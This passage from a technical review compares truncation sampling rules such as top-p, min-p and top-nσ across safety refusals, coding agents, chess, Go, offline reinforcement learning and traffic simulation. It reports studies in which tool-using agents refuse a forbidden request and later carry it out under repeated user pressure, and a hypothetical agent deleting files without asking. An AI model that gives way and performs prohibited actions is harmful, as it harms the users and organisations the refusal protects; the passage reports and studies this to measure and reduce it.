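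An unnecessary reset usually does little harm in a conversation. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) discards less text by letting the model return to any earlier point, and *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model output the type of violation and then how far to go back. These methods spread the correction over several tokens, so a threshold rule could remove one that would have survived as a single reset token.

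Discarding an agent's text doesn't undo what a tool has already done. When an agent writes a deletion command and then a reset, the reset helps only if the surrounding program waits for it before running the command.

### Refusals by agents that use tools

Agents often have to refuse more than once. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces where a user might claim prior approval or rephrase a forbidden request. The conversations averaged 14.7 turns, and a run counted as unsafe if the agent carried out a prohibited action. GPT-4o did so in 5 percent of runs limited to one turn and in 22 percent of full runs. Some agents refused at first and complied later.

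Repeated requests make it more valuable to protect a likely refusal. If an agent refuses with probability 0.98 at each of 14 requests, exact sampling gives it only a 75 percent chance of refusing every time. Top-p 0.95 makes it refuse every time, provided a single token determines whether it refuses. If the agent instead refuses with probability 0.02, exact sampling produces at least one refusal in 25 percent of runs and top-p 0.95 produces none. However, a single refusal may not help much when the user asks again, because a prohibited data transfer needs to happen only once. Under repeated requests, truncation can therefore prevent more harm when refusal is likely than it causes when refusal is rare. The balance would be different for a request made only once, where one refusal could be enough to prevent the harm.

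Protecting the opening words of a response may not be enough to maintain a refusal. In 31 of 250 responses, the model initially refused under SafeDecoding but then agreed to the request. An agent could make the same reversal many turns later, at a decision point that a rule for the first two tokens doesn't cover.

Repeated runs exposed more failures in every model that Asif and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest, failed in 3 percent of test configurations with one run and at least once in 8 percent with five. GPT-4o failed in 23 percent with one run and 42 percent with five. If every run of a model had the same independent risk of failure, the five-run figures would have been 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73 percent for GPT-4o, so the failures cluster in certain configurations, much as they did in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. Some of the variation comes from the simulated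 user, which adapts each message to the agent's previous one. Asif and colleagues compared models and types of pressure, not truncation rules, so their results can't show which failures a cutoff would have prevented or caused.

A fixed environment would make it easier to compare refusals under different cutoffs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measures how much tool-calling agents vary between runs on 19 tasks, using ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same call. It doesn't study refusals, but researchers could use a similar setup and include some tasks that the agent should refuse. They could keep the temperature at one, change only the cutoff, and count the prohibited actions the agent takes and the legitimate tasks it declines.

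## Experiments on correct answers and agent tasks

The effect of truncation on the rate of correct results depends mostly on the temperature. Up to a temperature of 1.0, the usual cutoffs make little difference to most models' average accuracy, though some very strict rules reduce accuracy on competition mathematics even at 0.6. At higher temperatures, a suitable cutoff can keep a model from writing gibberish. Nearly all of this evidence consists of average scores, which can rise even if a few tasks become unsolvable.

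### The case for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues tested min-p mainly on Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They compared the rules at fixed temperatures, with min-p at 0.05 or 0.1 and top-p at 0.9. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 3.0 |
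|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no truncation | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K, top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0 |
| GPQA, no truncation | 27.2 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| GPQA, top-p | 29.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 24.6 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on GPQA, so min-p's result at a temperature of 3.0 shows only that the model could still name an option, not that it could choose the right one. GSM8K is more informative because guessing rarely works there. At a temperature of 1.5, min-p clearly beat top-p on GSM8K, but it got only about half as many answers right as either rule did at 0.7. Lowering the temperature would therefore have improved this model's accuracy more than changing the rule.

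Results on GPQA were similar for the much larger Mistral Large. At a temperature of 2.0, min-p scored 27.5 percent and top-p scored 21.2 percent. At 1.0 they were almost level, with 34.6 and 34.4 percent. The highest score in the comparison was 40.2 percent, from top-p at a temperature of 0.5.

Both cutoffs helped Mistral 7B on GSM8K at temperature 1.0, where plain sampling got only 17.5 percent right. La Rosa found no comparable gain with a later version trained to follow instructions, so the benefit may depend on the model version or the prompt.

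### Equal tuning for every rule

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, challenged the claim that min-p is better in general. A sampling rule tends to look better when researchers try more settings for it and report the best one. In the min-p paper's creative-writing test, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain sampling.

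Schaeffer and colleagues compared top-k, top-p and min-p with equal amounts of tuning. They ran GSM8K on nine models, each with and without training to follow instructions, using 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings per truncation rule, which gave each rule 186 combinations. For every N from 1 to 100, they picked N combinations at random for each rule and kept the best score, repeating this 150 times.

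In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reported that the choice of sampling rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions and that top-p did better for the other three. Min-p's developers objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, although the command came from their own public notebook. A second sweep with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher on two Gemma 2 models.

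Nguyen and colleagues answered other criticisms in a revised version of their paper. They defend comparisons at a fixed temperature, arguing that users usually pick a temperature and keep it. They also added a comparison of 20 settings per rule, in which the model answered each GSM8K problem several times and the majority answer counted. Min-p offered better combinations of accuracy and variety among the correct answers. They say a new human study of story quality supports their original findings. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from the same human data that min-p has no advantage at the settings that give the best stories.

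The two sides partly answer different questions. Min-p helps at a fixed high temperature, but if a developer can choose the temperature, the evidence gives little reason to expect more correct answers from min-p than from top-p or plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues say that this broader conclusion needs more research, and their sweep covers only one test.

In La Rosa's tests at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the six robust models gained little from truncation and usually lost little. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which was already losing accuracy at 1.0, where min-p and top-nσ each raised its multiple-choice score by about 11 points.

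### Hard questions and strict cutoffs

A truncation rule can help even when correct answers are rare. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) tested the very small model Qwen3-0.6B at a fixed temperature of 1.5, varying only min-p. The questions came from Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about what people believe other people believe. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly less than 30 percent of the time even at the best min-p setting. Using a single min-p setting for every question raised the average success rate per attempt from 6.6 to 9.7 percent.

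As the earlier arithmetic showed, an outcome can be improbable as a whole without requiring any improbable token. At a temperature of 1.5, stray tokens probably spoil many such correct answers, and truncation prevents some of these errors.

The opposite happened with stricter rules on competition mathematics. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that reasoned at length before answering, using 123 problems with two attempts at each. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on min-p. Along with the familiar rules, the comparison included Top-H, which adds tokens from most to least probable until the entropy of the allowed set reaches a chosen share of the full distribution's entropy, here 40 percent.

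| Rule | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 42.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 41.7% | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 41.2% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| Top-H 0.4 | 33.2% | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| P-less | 31.2% | 33.1% | 37.5% |

At temperature 0.6, p-less sampling scored 11 points lower than top-p. Of the attempts that only one of the two methods solved, top-p solved 225 and p-less solved 59, so the gap is not due to chance. The accuracy of both p-less and Top-H rose with temperature. Both rules admit more tokens at higher temperatures, so this is consistent with their being too strict at 0.6.

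The removed tokens were not necessarily rare. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, p-less sampling keeps only the first. Greedy decoding, which is even stricter, scored 30.6 percent, and 50 to 61 percent of its solutions on these mathematics tests ended in a loop. Loops may also explain part of p-less sampling's lower score, since it often leaves only one token to choose from.

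These are the clearest results so far in which a truncation rule lowers accuracy at an ordinary temperature, but they compare one cutoff with another and don't show that top-p 0.95 does worse than no cutoff. At temperature 1.0, min-p beat top-p by about 4 points, which suggests that top-p was still keeping some harmful tokens.

### Estimating what a cutoff keeps and admits

Accuracy combines the loss of good tokens with the removal of bad ones. Zhou and colleagues tried to measure the two separately with their tree of Wikipedia sentences. For each sentence opening, they found the shortest stretch from the top of the model's ranking that includes every next word found in the data. If A* is this reference set and A is the set that a rule allows, then

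recall = min(|A|/|A*|, 1) and risk = max(|A|/|A*| − 1, 0),

where the bars mean the number of tokens in a set. Recall estimates how much of the acceptable range the rule keeps, and risk estimates how far the rule goes beyond it.

Suppose the acceptable words rank 1st, 2nd, 5th and 20th. The reference set has 20 tokens. Top-k with k = 5 keeps three of the four words, but its recall is only 5/20, or 0.25. With k = 40, recall is 1 and risk is also 1. Zhou and colleagues deliberately don't count the 16 unsuitable tokens in the reference set toward risk or any other penalty, because a rule that cuts from the bottom of the ranking can't remove them without also losing the 20th word.

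They then adjusted each rule until its average risk reached the same level, so that no rule could score well just by being looser. The table gives the average recall for Llama-3-8B. Mirostat adjusts its cutoff to keep the text about equally surprising throughout, and adaptive sampling is designed to keep the entropy close to its original value.

| Rule | Recall at risk 1 | Recall at risk 5 | Recall at risk 15 |
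|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sampling | 0.260 | 0.343 | 0.418 |
| Mirostat | 0.230 | 0.318 | 0.393 |
| Top-k | 0.228 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| Eta sampling | 0.181 | 0.271 | 0.373 |
| Top-p | 0.154 | 0.224 | 0.326 |

Top-p did worst at every level. Zhou and colleagues had to lower p to about 0.54 to keep top-p's average risk at 1. Its risk also varied three to four times as much as top-k's between sentence openings, so p probably had to be low for all of them because top-p admitted far too many tokens after a few. They didn't test min-p or locally typical sampling.

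Every rule in the table removes more than half of the acceptable range, even at a risk of 15. This doesn't mean that an agent would lose half of its useful actions, because Wikipedia sentences can begin in a huge number of ways, whereas an agent choosing a tool may have only five sensible options. The measure also counts all acceptable words equally, although losing one action can matter more than losing a hundred synonyms.

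As a check, Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Without truncation, it answered 42.1 percent correctly. Top-p scored between 35.5 and 38.9 percent at the three risk levels, and greedy decoding scored 33.8 percent. Truncation is likely to do harm on these questions because the most probable answer is often a popular mistake. But top-k at k = 64 scored 43.6 percent, slightly more than sampling without truncation, so truncation isn't always harmful even here.

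### Searching everything that a cutoff allows

A cutoff reduces the possible texts to a smaller tree that branches only where more than one token survives. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, search this tree systematically instead of sampling from it at random. Their method, Distinct Leaf Enumeration (DLE), first generates a greedy answer and records the other tokens that survived at each step. It then completes the most probable unexplored branch greedily and repeats the process, so no two answers are the same.

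They measure progress by coverage, which for a set of answers L is

m(L) = Σ Q(x), summed over the answers x in L,

where Q(x) is the probability of an answer after truncation. In the file-deletion example, top-p 0.95 leaves only deleting and listing. An agent that has tried both has a coverage of 1, the maximum, even though it has never asked the user. Asking has a probability of zero under Q, so it can't add to coverage or reduce it.

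DLE helps substantially when an action remains after the cutoff. Listing has a probability of 0.083 after top-p 0.95, so eight random samples would include it only half the time, while DLE reaches it on its second attempt.

Most of the paper's experiments use Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. One uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the model solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts.

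| Method | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1, no truncation | 18.3% | 26.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling, T = 0.6, no truncation | 31.1% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| Sampling, top-p 0.95 and top-k 10 | 31.7% | 36.6% | 45.7% |
| Sampling, min-p 0.1 | 32.9% | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| Sampling, epsilon 0.05 | 32.9% | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| DLE, min-p 0.1 | 38.4% | 45.1% | 53.0% |

Truncation did much better than plain sampling at a temperature of 1, but no better than plain sampling at 0.6. Going from two attempts to eight added 28 solved tasks for plain sampling at 0.6 and 22 for min-p. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, which implies that an agent that keeps its rare options should gain more from extra attempts. However, a difference of six tasks is too small to confirm this, and eight attempts are usually too few to find a solution that turns up once in a hundred.

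Li and colleagues also found that higher coverage went with higher accuracy on GSM8K. Coverage doesn't measure whether correct answers lay outside the tree, and they didn't report how many did. The only indirect evidence here is that when they lowered the epsilon floor and let in more tokens, random sampling became less accurate, while DLE's accuracy leveled off. The new tokens apparently did little for DLE, but DLE explores the most probable branches first, so it would reach most of those tokens late or never.

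With a high floor, the tree can be small enough for DLE to search completely in fewer than 32 attempts. If a complete search finds no correct answer, no method that draws from the same tree can solve that problem at that cutoff. Running the model on those problems without truncation would then show which ones it could otherwise have solved. For short tasks with automatic checks, researchers could use this comparison to count the problems whose rare solutions truncation removes.

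### Coding agents at three temperatures

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Roush and colleagues. They used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent receives a code repository and a description of a real bug, and succeeds if its changes pass the repository's tests. They applied temperature before truncation and varied only the truncation rule, keeping the model, tasks and temperature the same.

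The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 issues. The last two columns compare each rule with top-p at a temperature of 1.

| Rule | Solved, T = 1 | Solved, T = 1.5 | Solved, T = 2 | Solved only by this rule | Solved only by top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 34 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Top-k 50 | 37 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 36 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Min-p 0.1 | 35 | 50 | 16 | 12 | 13 |
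| Top-H 0.4 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| P-less | 33 | 49 | 50 | 8 | 11 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 | 9 | 9 |

At a temperature of 1, no rule differed significantly from top-p. At a temperature of 2, plain sampling, top-k, top-p and Top-H solved nothing, while top-nσ solved 51 issues. Two larger Qwen3.5 models showed the same pattern at 2, as did all three models on 100 new issues. With Gemma-4-31B, however, every rule solved about half of the issues at 1.5. Roush and colleagues suspect that this model's built-in limit on large logits keeps its distribution sharp at high temperatures.

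Most failures at high temperature came from malformed commands, since one stray character can make a command unusable. At temperature 1.5, Qwen agents with top-k wrote an average of 15 commands per run that the surrounding program couldn't read, compared with 6.6 with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ. The tail here was largely noise, so removing it helped the agent.

More surprisingly, top-nσ did better at temperature 2 than at temperature 1 on these 100 issues. Its allowed set is the same at every temperature, so the higher temperature only made the less likely tokens in that set more probable. At temperature 1, some runs used up all their steps before the agent submitted a solution. This happened less often at higher temperatures, possibly because a little more variety helped the agent get out of unproductive sequences. But on the fresh issues, the same model with top-nσ solved 46 at both temperatures.

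Roush and colleagues also tried always keeping at least two tokens, to guard against overly strict cutoffs. In stories forced to run to 16,000 tokens at a temperature of 2, this almost eliminated loops under top-nσ. But it harmed coding agents, whose success rate with top-nσ fell to 42 percent at a temperature of 1.5 and 22 percent at 2, because a second token was now available even in the middle of an exact command. This further supports protecting particular actions only where they are appropriate.

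### Equal averages on different issues

At a temperature of 1, min-p solved 35 of the 100 issues and top-p solved 36, but their results differed on 25 issues. Plain sampling solved seven issues that top-p missed, and top-p solved nine that plain sampling missed.

An agent using top-p might have solved some of those seven issues on another attempt, since each agent tried each issue only once and two runs with identical settings can end differently. In a separate test with 50 issues and more steps, Roush and colleagues repeated the whole comparison. At a temperature of 1, agents solved fewer issues the second time under all six rules that were tested both times, with drops of 8 to 20 percentage points. Those drops are at least as large as most differences between the rules.

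A benchmark average can also rise while an agent loses the ability to solve some tasks. Suppose a cutoff raises the agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent on 90 tasks and lowers it from 5 percent to zero on ten others. The average rises from 45.5 to 54 percent, but the agent can no longer solve those ten tasks, however often it tries. This loss matters most to a developer who can make many attempts.

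Detecting such a loss takes many runs of the same task. An agent that solves an issue in 5 percent of runs needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once. Comparing two rules on 100 issues this way would take 11,800 runs. Roush and colleagues used 4,200 runs to compare seven rules, three temperatures and three Qwen models on the original issues. A researcher could start with the seven issues that only plain sampling solved and run top-p 59 times on each, for a total of 413 runs.

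Even if every top-p run failed, the cause would be unclear. A successful run without top-p might contain a token that top-p excludes, but that token could be an irrelevant choice of words. Roush and colleagues recorded how many tokens each rule kept and how many commands were malformed, but not which useful commands each rule excluded. No agent experiment appears to have labeled the excluded actions as helpful or harmful.

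### Security tasks and looser cutoffs

Two studies of agents suggest that a looser cutoff might help with some tasks. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) varied top-p for agents solving capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden string. Success rates were stable across most values of top-p and rose noticeably only at the highest. The paper suggests that values near 1.0 may suit strong models and open-ended challenges, while a moderate top-p with a low temperature remains a good default for tasks that need precision.

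These challenges favor exploration because a failed command usually wastes only one step, while one unusual idea can solve the whole task. The higher success rate is what one would expect if the right action was sometimes in the tail, but it doesn't prove this by itself.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared two agents at temperatures between 0.55 and 1.15. One used no truncation, and its success rate fell at the higher temperatures. The other used top-p 0.95 with top-k 64 and was less sensitive to temperature. The study attributes the difference to truncation. But the agents also ran on different models, which could also explain it, since La Rosa's thirteen models differed widely in their sensitivity to temperature without truncation.

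## Evidence from games, driving and offline reinforcement learning

Programs that play games or simulate traffic usually choose from a fixed list of moves, and another program can often score the result of each choice. Researchers can therefore check whether an improbable action was good, which they can rarely do for a language agent. Cutting improbable actions helps when a system imitates players who make scattered mistakes, or when it has poor estimates of the value of rare actions, but keeping them helps when the system can test an action before taking it.

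### A min-p rule for actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In the offline (or batch) version, the program learns from a fixed record of another player's actions and can't try actions itself. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested several offline methods, including a new one called discrete batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), on nine Atari video games.

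BCQ trains two networks. The first imitates the record and gives G(a), the probability that the recorded player would take action a in the current situation. The second estimates Q(a), the total reward that will follow from action a. BCQ then takes the action with the highest Q(a) among those that satisfy

G(a) / max G > τ.

BCQ's action filter is the min-p rule, with τ as the threshold. Fujimoto and colleagues set τ to 0.3, which is much stricter than the 0.05 to 0.1 that Nguyen and colleagues later suggested for text. BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning when τ is zero and pure imitation when τ is one.

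BCQ uses the cutoff because value estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the record. Q-learning updates its estimate for one action using the highest estimate among the actions available next. Suppose one recorded action is worth 10 and ten unrecorded ones are worth 5, but each of the ten has an independent 10 percent chance of an estimate above 10. An unrecorded action then has the highest estimate 65 percent of the time, and the error spreads to earlier estimates. A program that could play the game while learning would try the overestimated action and correct the estimate. BCQ learns only from the record, so it applies the cutoff during these updates as well as when it plays.

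The dataset contained 10 million steps from a partly trained player that sometimes acted at random. BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games, and ordinary Q-learning did poorly. In most games, however, BCQ only played as well as the recorded player did without its random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues call this closer to "robust imitation" than to real offline learning.

The experimental settings suggest why. The player acted at random about 16 percent of the time overall. In a game with six possible actions, its usual action would have a probability of about 0.87 and each of the others about 0.027, or 0.03 times as much. An accurate imitation network would put the others far below the threshold of 0.3, so BCQ could only choose the usual action. More than one action would pass the threshold only where the network could not clearly predict the usual action.

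*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the recorded player never takes the best action in some situation, BCQ can't discover it, no matter how large the record is. BCQ's threshold also rules out actions that the player took only rarely.

Other offline methods don't remove rare actions. KL-control, which Fujimoto and colleagues also tested, subtracts a penalty of −log G(a) instead. At their settings, an action with a probability of 0.01 had a penalty of 4.6, which 9.2 points of extra reward would offset. KL-control often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged, but it performed well in the two games where the estimates stayed stable. SPIBB, which Fujimoto and colleagues described but didn't test, keeps actions with too little data at the probability the recorded player gave them and moves the remaining probability to the best of the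 other actions. The question in the file-deletion example would therefore keep its 2.5 percent chance if the record had too few questions to judge.

The original version of BCQ drew several candidate actions from the imitation network and took the one with the highest estimated value, instead of applying a fixed threshold. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) adapted BCQ to conversation, using a pretrained model in place of the imitation network. If an agent drew ten candidates this way, an action with a probability of 0.025 would be among them 22 percent of the time.

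### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three small language models on written records of human chess games. The first model's training data included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The third model didn't surpass the players in its data.

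With exact sampling, a perfectly trained model can't beat its best teacher on average. It plays each move as often as its teachers did, so its expected result in any position is the average of theirs. At a very low temperature, the model instead takes a majority vote, almost always playing the move its teachers chose most often. Suppose every teacher finds the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks evenly among twelve worse moves, each with probability 0.05. The model then plays the best move 40 percent of the time with exact sampling and every time with greedy decoding.

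Ordinary cutoffs would do much less here. Min-p at 0.1 sets a floor of 0.04 and keeps all thirteen moves, and top-p at 0.95 removes only one. Because the experiment varied temperature rather than the truncation rule, it shows the benefit of nearly always taking the most probable move but doesn't show whether a mild cutoff helps.

The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. If four out of five always make a tempting capture, and the fifth knows that the capture loses and plays the right move instead, the right move has a probability of 0.2 and greedy decoding never selects it. The paper's theorem about several experts excludes this case by assuming that players who don't know the best move choose at random.

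To see where the gains came from, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to score moves in 100 games by the 1000-rated model. Near-greedy play raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, compared with moves drawn at temperature one in the same positions. It also matched Stockfish's first choice 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent at temperature one. The gain in winning chances was concentrated in a few positions, and exceeded 5 points in some of them. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

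The model trained on players rated up to 1500 may have had fewer scattered errors to remove. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose.

Two details of the setup matter for agents. The models wrote each move one character at a time, so greedy decoding didn't necessarily choose the most probable move. If two knight moves have a probability of 0.2 each and a pawn move has 0.35, the letter N that begins both knight moves has 0.4, so greedy decoding plays a knight move. A model also lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the five tries are almost always identical, so retrying helps little. The low-temperature models did well despite this disadvantage.

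Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caution that removing errors doesn't produce solutions that no human expert could devise. Removing errors therefore doesn't explain a move that experts would almost never play.

### Move 37 and the search that found it

The best-known move of this kind comes from AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, an online reference entry, AlphaGo estimated that there was about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

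Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, describes two networks: a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaGo combined them in a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that tried move a, and P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, known as the prior. N is the number of simulations that passed through the position, n(a) is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few trials. A move's bonus keeps growing while the simulations try other moves, so the search eventually tries any move with a prior above zero.

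Suppose c is 1, untried moves start with a Q of zero, and the favorite has a prior close to one and an average result of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 260 simulations. For a prior of 0.0001, it takes about a million, or about 58,000 if c is 5. If the move then turns out well, its Q rises and the search returns to it. If the prior is zero, the bonus is also zero, and the search does not try the move as long as any other move scores above zero. A program that removed moves with min-p at 0.05 before searching would never try any of these moves.

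AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search during training. This gave it a chance to explore moves to which its network gave a low probability.

Move 37 is strong evidence against removing low-probability moves before a search, but it only weakly supports exact sampling. AlphaGo could benefit from a rare move because it could evaluate the move before playing it. A program that only sampled from the model of human play would choose Move 37 about once in 10,000 such positions. It would choose each other move with the same prior just as often, and many of those moves would be bad.

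### Cutoffs in simulated traffic

Developers of self-driving cars test them in simulated traffic. Some simulators generate traffic much as a language model generates text. Each token stands for a short movement, such as half a second of driving, and the model draws one for every vehicle at each step. Researchers often compare these simulators on the benchmark from *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), which defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behavior, so a simulator can lose points by leaving out rare movements.

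In *Trajeglish*, Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023) report that their driving simulator scored 0.518 on Waymo's benchmark with top-p 0.995 at a temperature of 1.25, and 0.531 with no truncation at 1.5. Because the temperature also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff. They suggest that the score heavily penalizes a simulator for failing to cover the range of what drivers do. After Waymo corrected how the benchmark detects collisions and departures from the road, exact sampling gave the best score.

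Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, varied only the cutoff. They argue that a fixed top-k misses improbable but useful "hidden gem" movements. Their rule raises k when the entropy is high. The table shows scores averaged over five runs, and higher scores mean more realistic traffic.

| Rule | Overall realism | Realism of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 5 | 0.7545 | 0.8013 |
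| Top-k, k = 32 | 0.7654 | 0.8056 |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 0.7629 | 0.8005 |
| Entropy-based k | 0.7670 | 0.8076 |

Among the fixed settings, k = 5 did best in the easiest 2 percent of scenes, while larger values did better in the hardest 2 percent. This would make sense if rare movements matter mostly in complicated traffic. But the differences are small. The paper reports spreads between 0.00 and 0.03 for these averages, and if the spreads are on the same scale as the averages, most of them are larger than most of the differences.

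The entropy-based rule also works differently from its description. Its formula is k = 16 + 64/(1 + exp(−h)), where h is the entropy. Since entropy is never negative, k can't fall below 48, so the rule is never as strict as the setting that did best in easy scenes.

Realistic traffic isn't always safe, because real drivers make mistakes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, measured accidents and violations directly. Their method, CRAFT, takes the 32 most probable movements for each vehicle, simulates the next step for each, and has a trained evaluator score the result from 0 to 1. It then samples a movement with a probability proportional to

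P(a) · exp(2R(a)),

where P(a) is the simulator's probability and R(a) is the score. The table shows the share of scenes with at least one problem.

| Method | Collision | Vehicle off the road | Traffic-light violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% | – |
| Top-k alone | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% | 2 ms |
| Top-k, scored by fixed rules | 15.5% | 20.3% | 36.7% | 492 ms |
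| CRAFT | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% | 77 ms |

Scoring the surviving movements prevented many problems that top-k alone allowed. Expanding the pool from 16 to 32 candidates improved the results, but expanding it further made them worse, which the researchers attribute to noisier candidates. CRAFT can't choose a movement outside its pool, even if the evaluator would have scored it highly.

Even a movement that isn't removed can remain very unlikely. The score can multiply the odds of one movement against another by at most e², or about 7.4. If the best movement has a probability of 0.001 and the most likely one has 0.9, CRAFT will still choose the best movement less than 1 percent of the time.

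Some dangerous movements are also too probable for a cutoff to remove. In one recorded scene, a car slows down, probably for an obstruction that the recording vehicle couldn't fully see. The ordinary simulator copies the braking and stops the car in the middle of a clear road, while CRAFT keeps it moving. CRAFT nevertheless scores lower on the benchmark's realism measure, 0.510 against 0.612, because its traffic differs more from the recording. A language model agent could similarly learn to delete files without checking, by copying users who skipped the check because they already knew about a backup.

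A simulator can also filter complete runs instead of individual movements. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated extra runs, checked them for collisions and departures from the road, and selected the safer ones. The off-road rate fell from 15.3 to 5.2 percent, but the collision rate fell only from 12.4 to 11.5 percent. Each scene took 7.6 seconds to generate instead of 0.7.

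### Scoring a language agent's actions

BCQ and min-p use the same formula, but the reason for the cutoff in BCQ doesn't apply to an agent that simply samples its next action. BCQ always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so one overestimate can make it choose a rare action every time, while an agent using exact sampling would still choose that action only rarely. The reason does apply when a reward model picks the best of several drafts. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that drawing more drafts can then make the chosen one worse, because some drafts get mistakenly high scores.

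A scorer also makes the choice of cutoff much more important. Suppose the agent in the file-deletion example takes the surviving action with the highest estimated value, and the scorer correctly ranks asking first. With a threshold of 0.02, the agent asks every time, whereas with ordinary min-p sampling at the same setting it would ask in only about 2.5 percent of draws. At BCQ's threshold of 0.3, only immediate deletion survives. If the scorer mistakenly ranks deleting the wider folder first, the threshold of 0.02 removes that disastrous action, which the agent would otherwise take every time.

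The majority-vote effect seen in chess probably also helps with parts of an agent's work where correct behavior is common and errors are scattered, such as the exact syntax of a command. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. But a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the training data shares, and it suppresses cautious behavior that only a minority of the data shows, such as asking before acting.

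Testing an action in advance is harder for a language agent than for a driving system. A driving system can use a traffic simulator to compute the next half second for 32 movements, then discard the bad ones. A language agent can test changes on a copy of a folder, but it can't send an email on a trial basis. Chess and Go also have clear rules for who won, while the value of asking a user a question depends on what the user would answer. Unlike a chess player, who has one way of making each move, an agent can express the same decision in many ways, so its 32 most probable responses might all be versions of "I'll delete the files now."

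A developer could avoid that last problem by scoring kinds of action instead of wordings. At a decision point, the program would list the actions the model favors and always add asking, refusing and stopping, whatever their probability. A cutoff could then not remove the cautious options before they are scored, but the agent would depend on the scorer to rate caution highly when it is worth the delay.

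## Experiments that train on truncated samples

A cutoff used during training can change the model itself, while one that a user sets affects only that user's runs. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on their own rollouts. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of good attempts more probable. This process can't reward an action that the sampler never draws.

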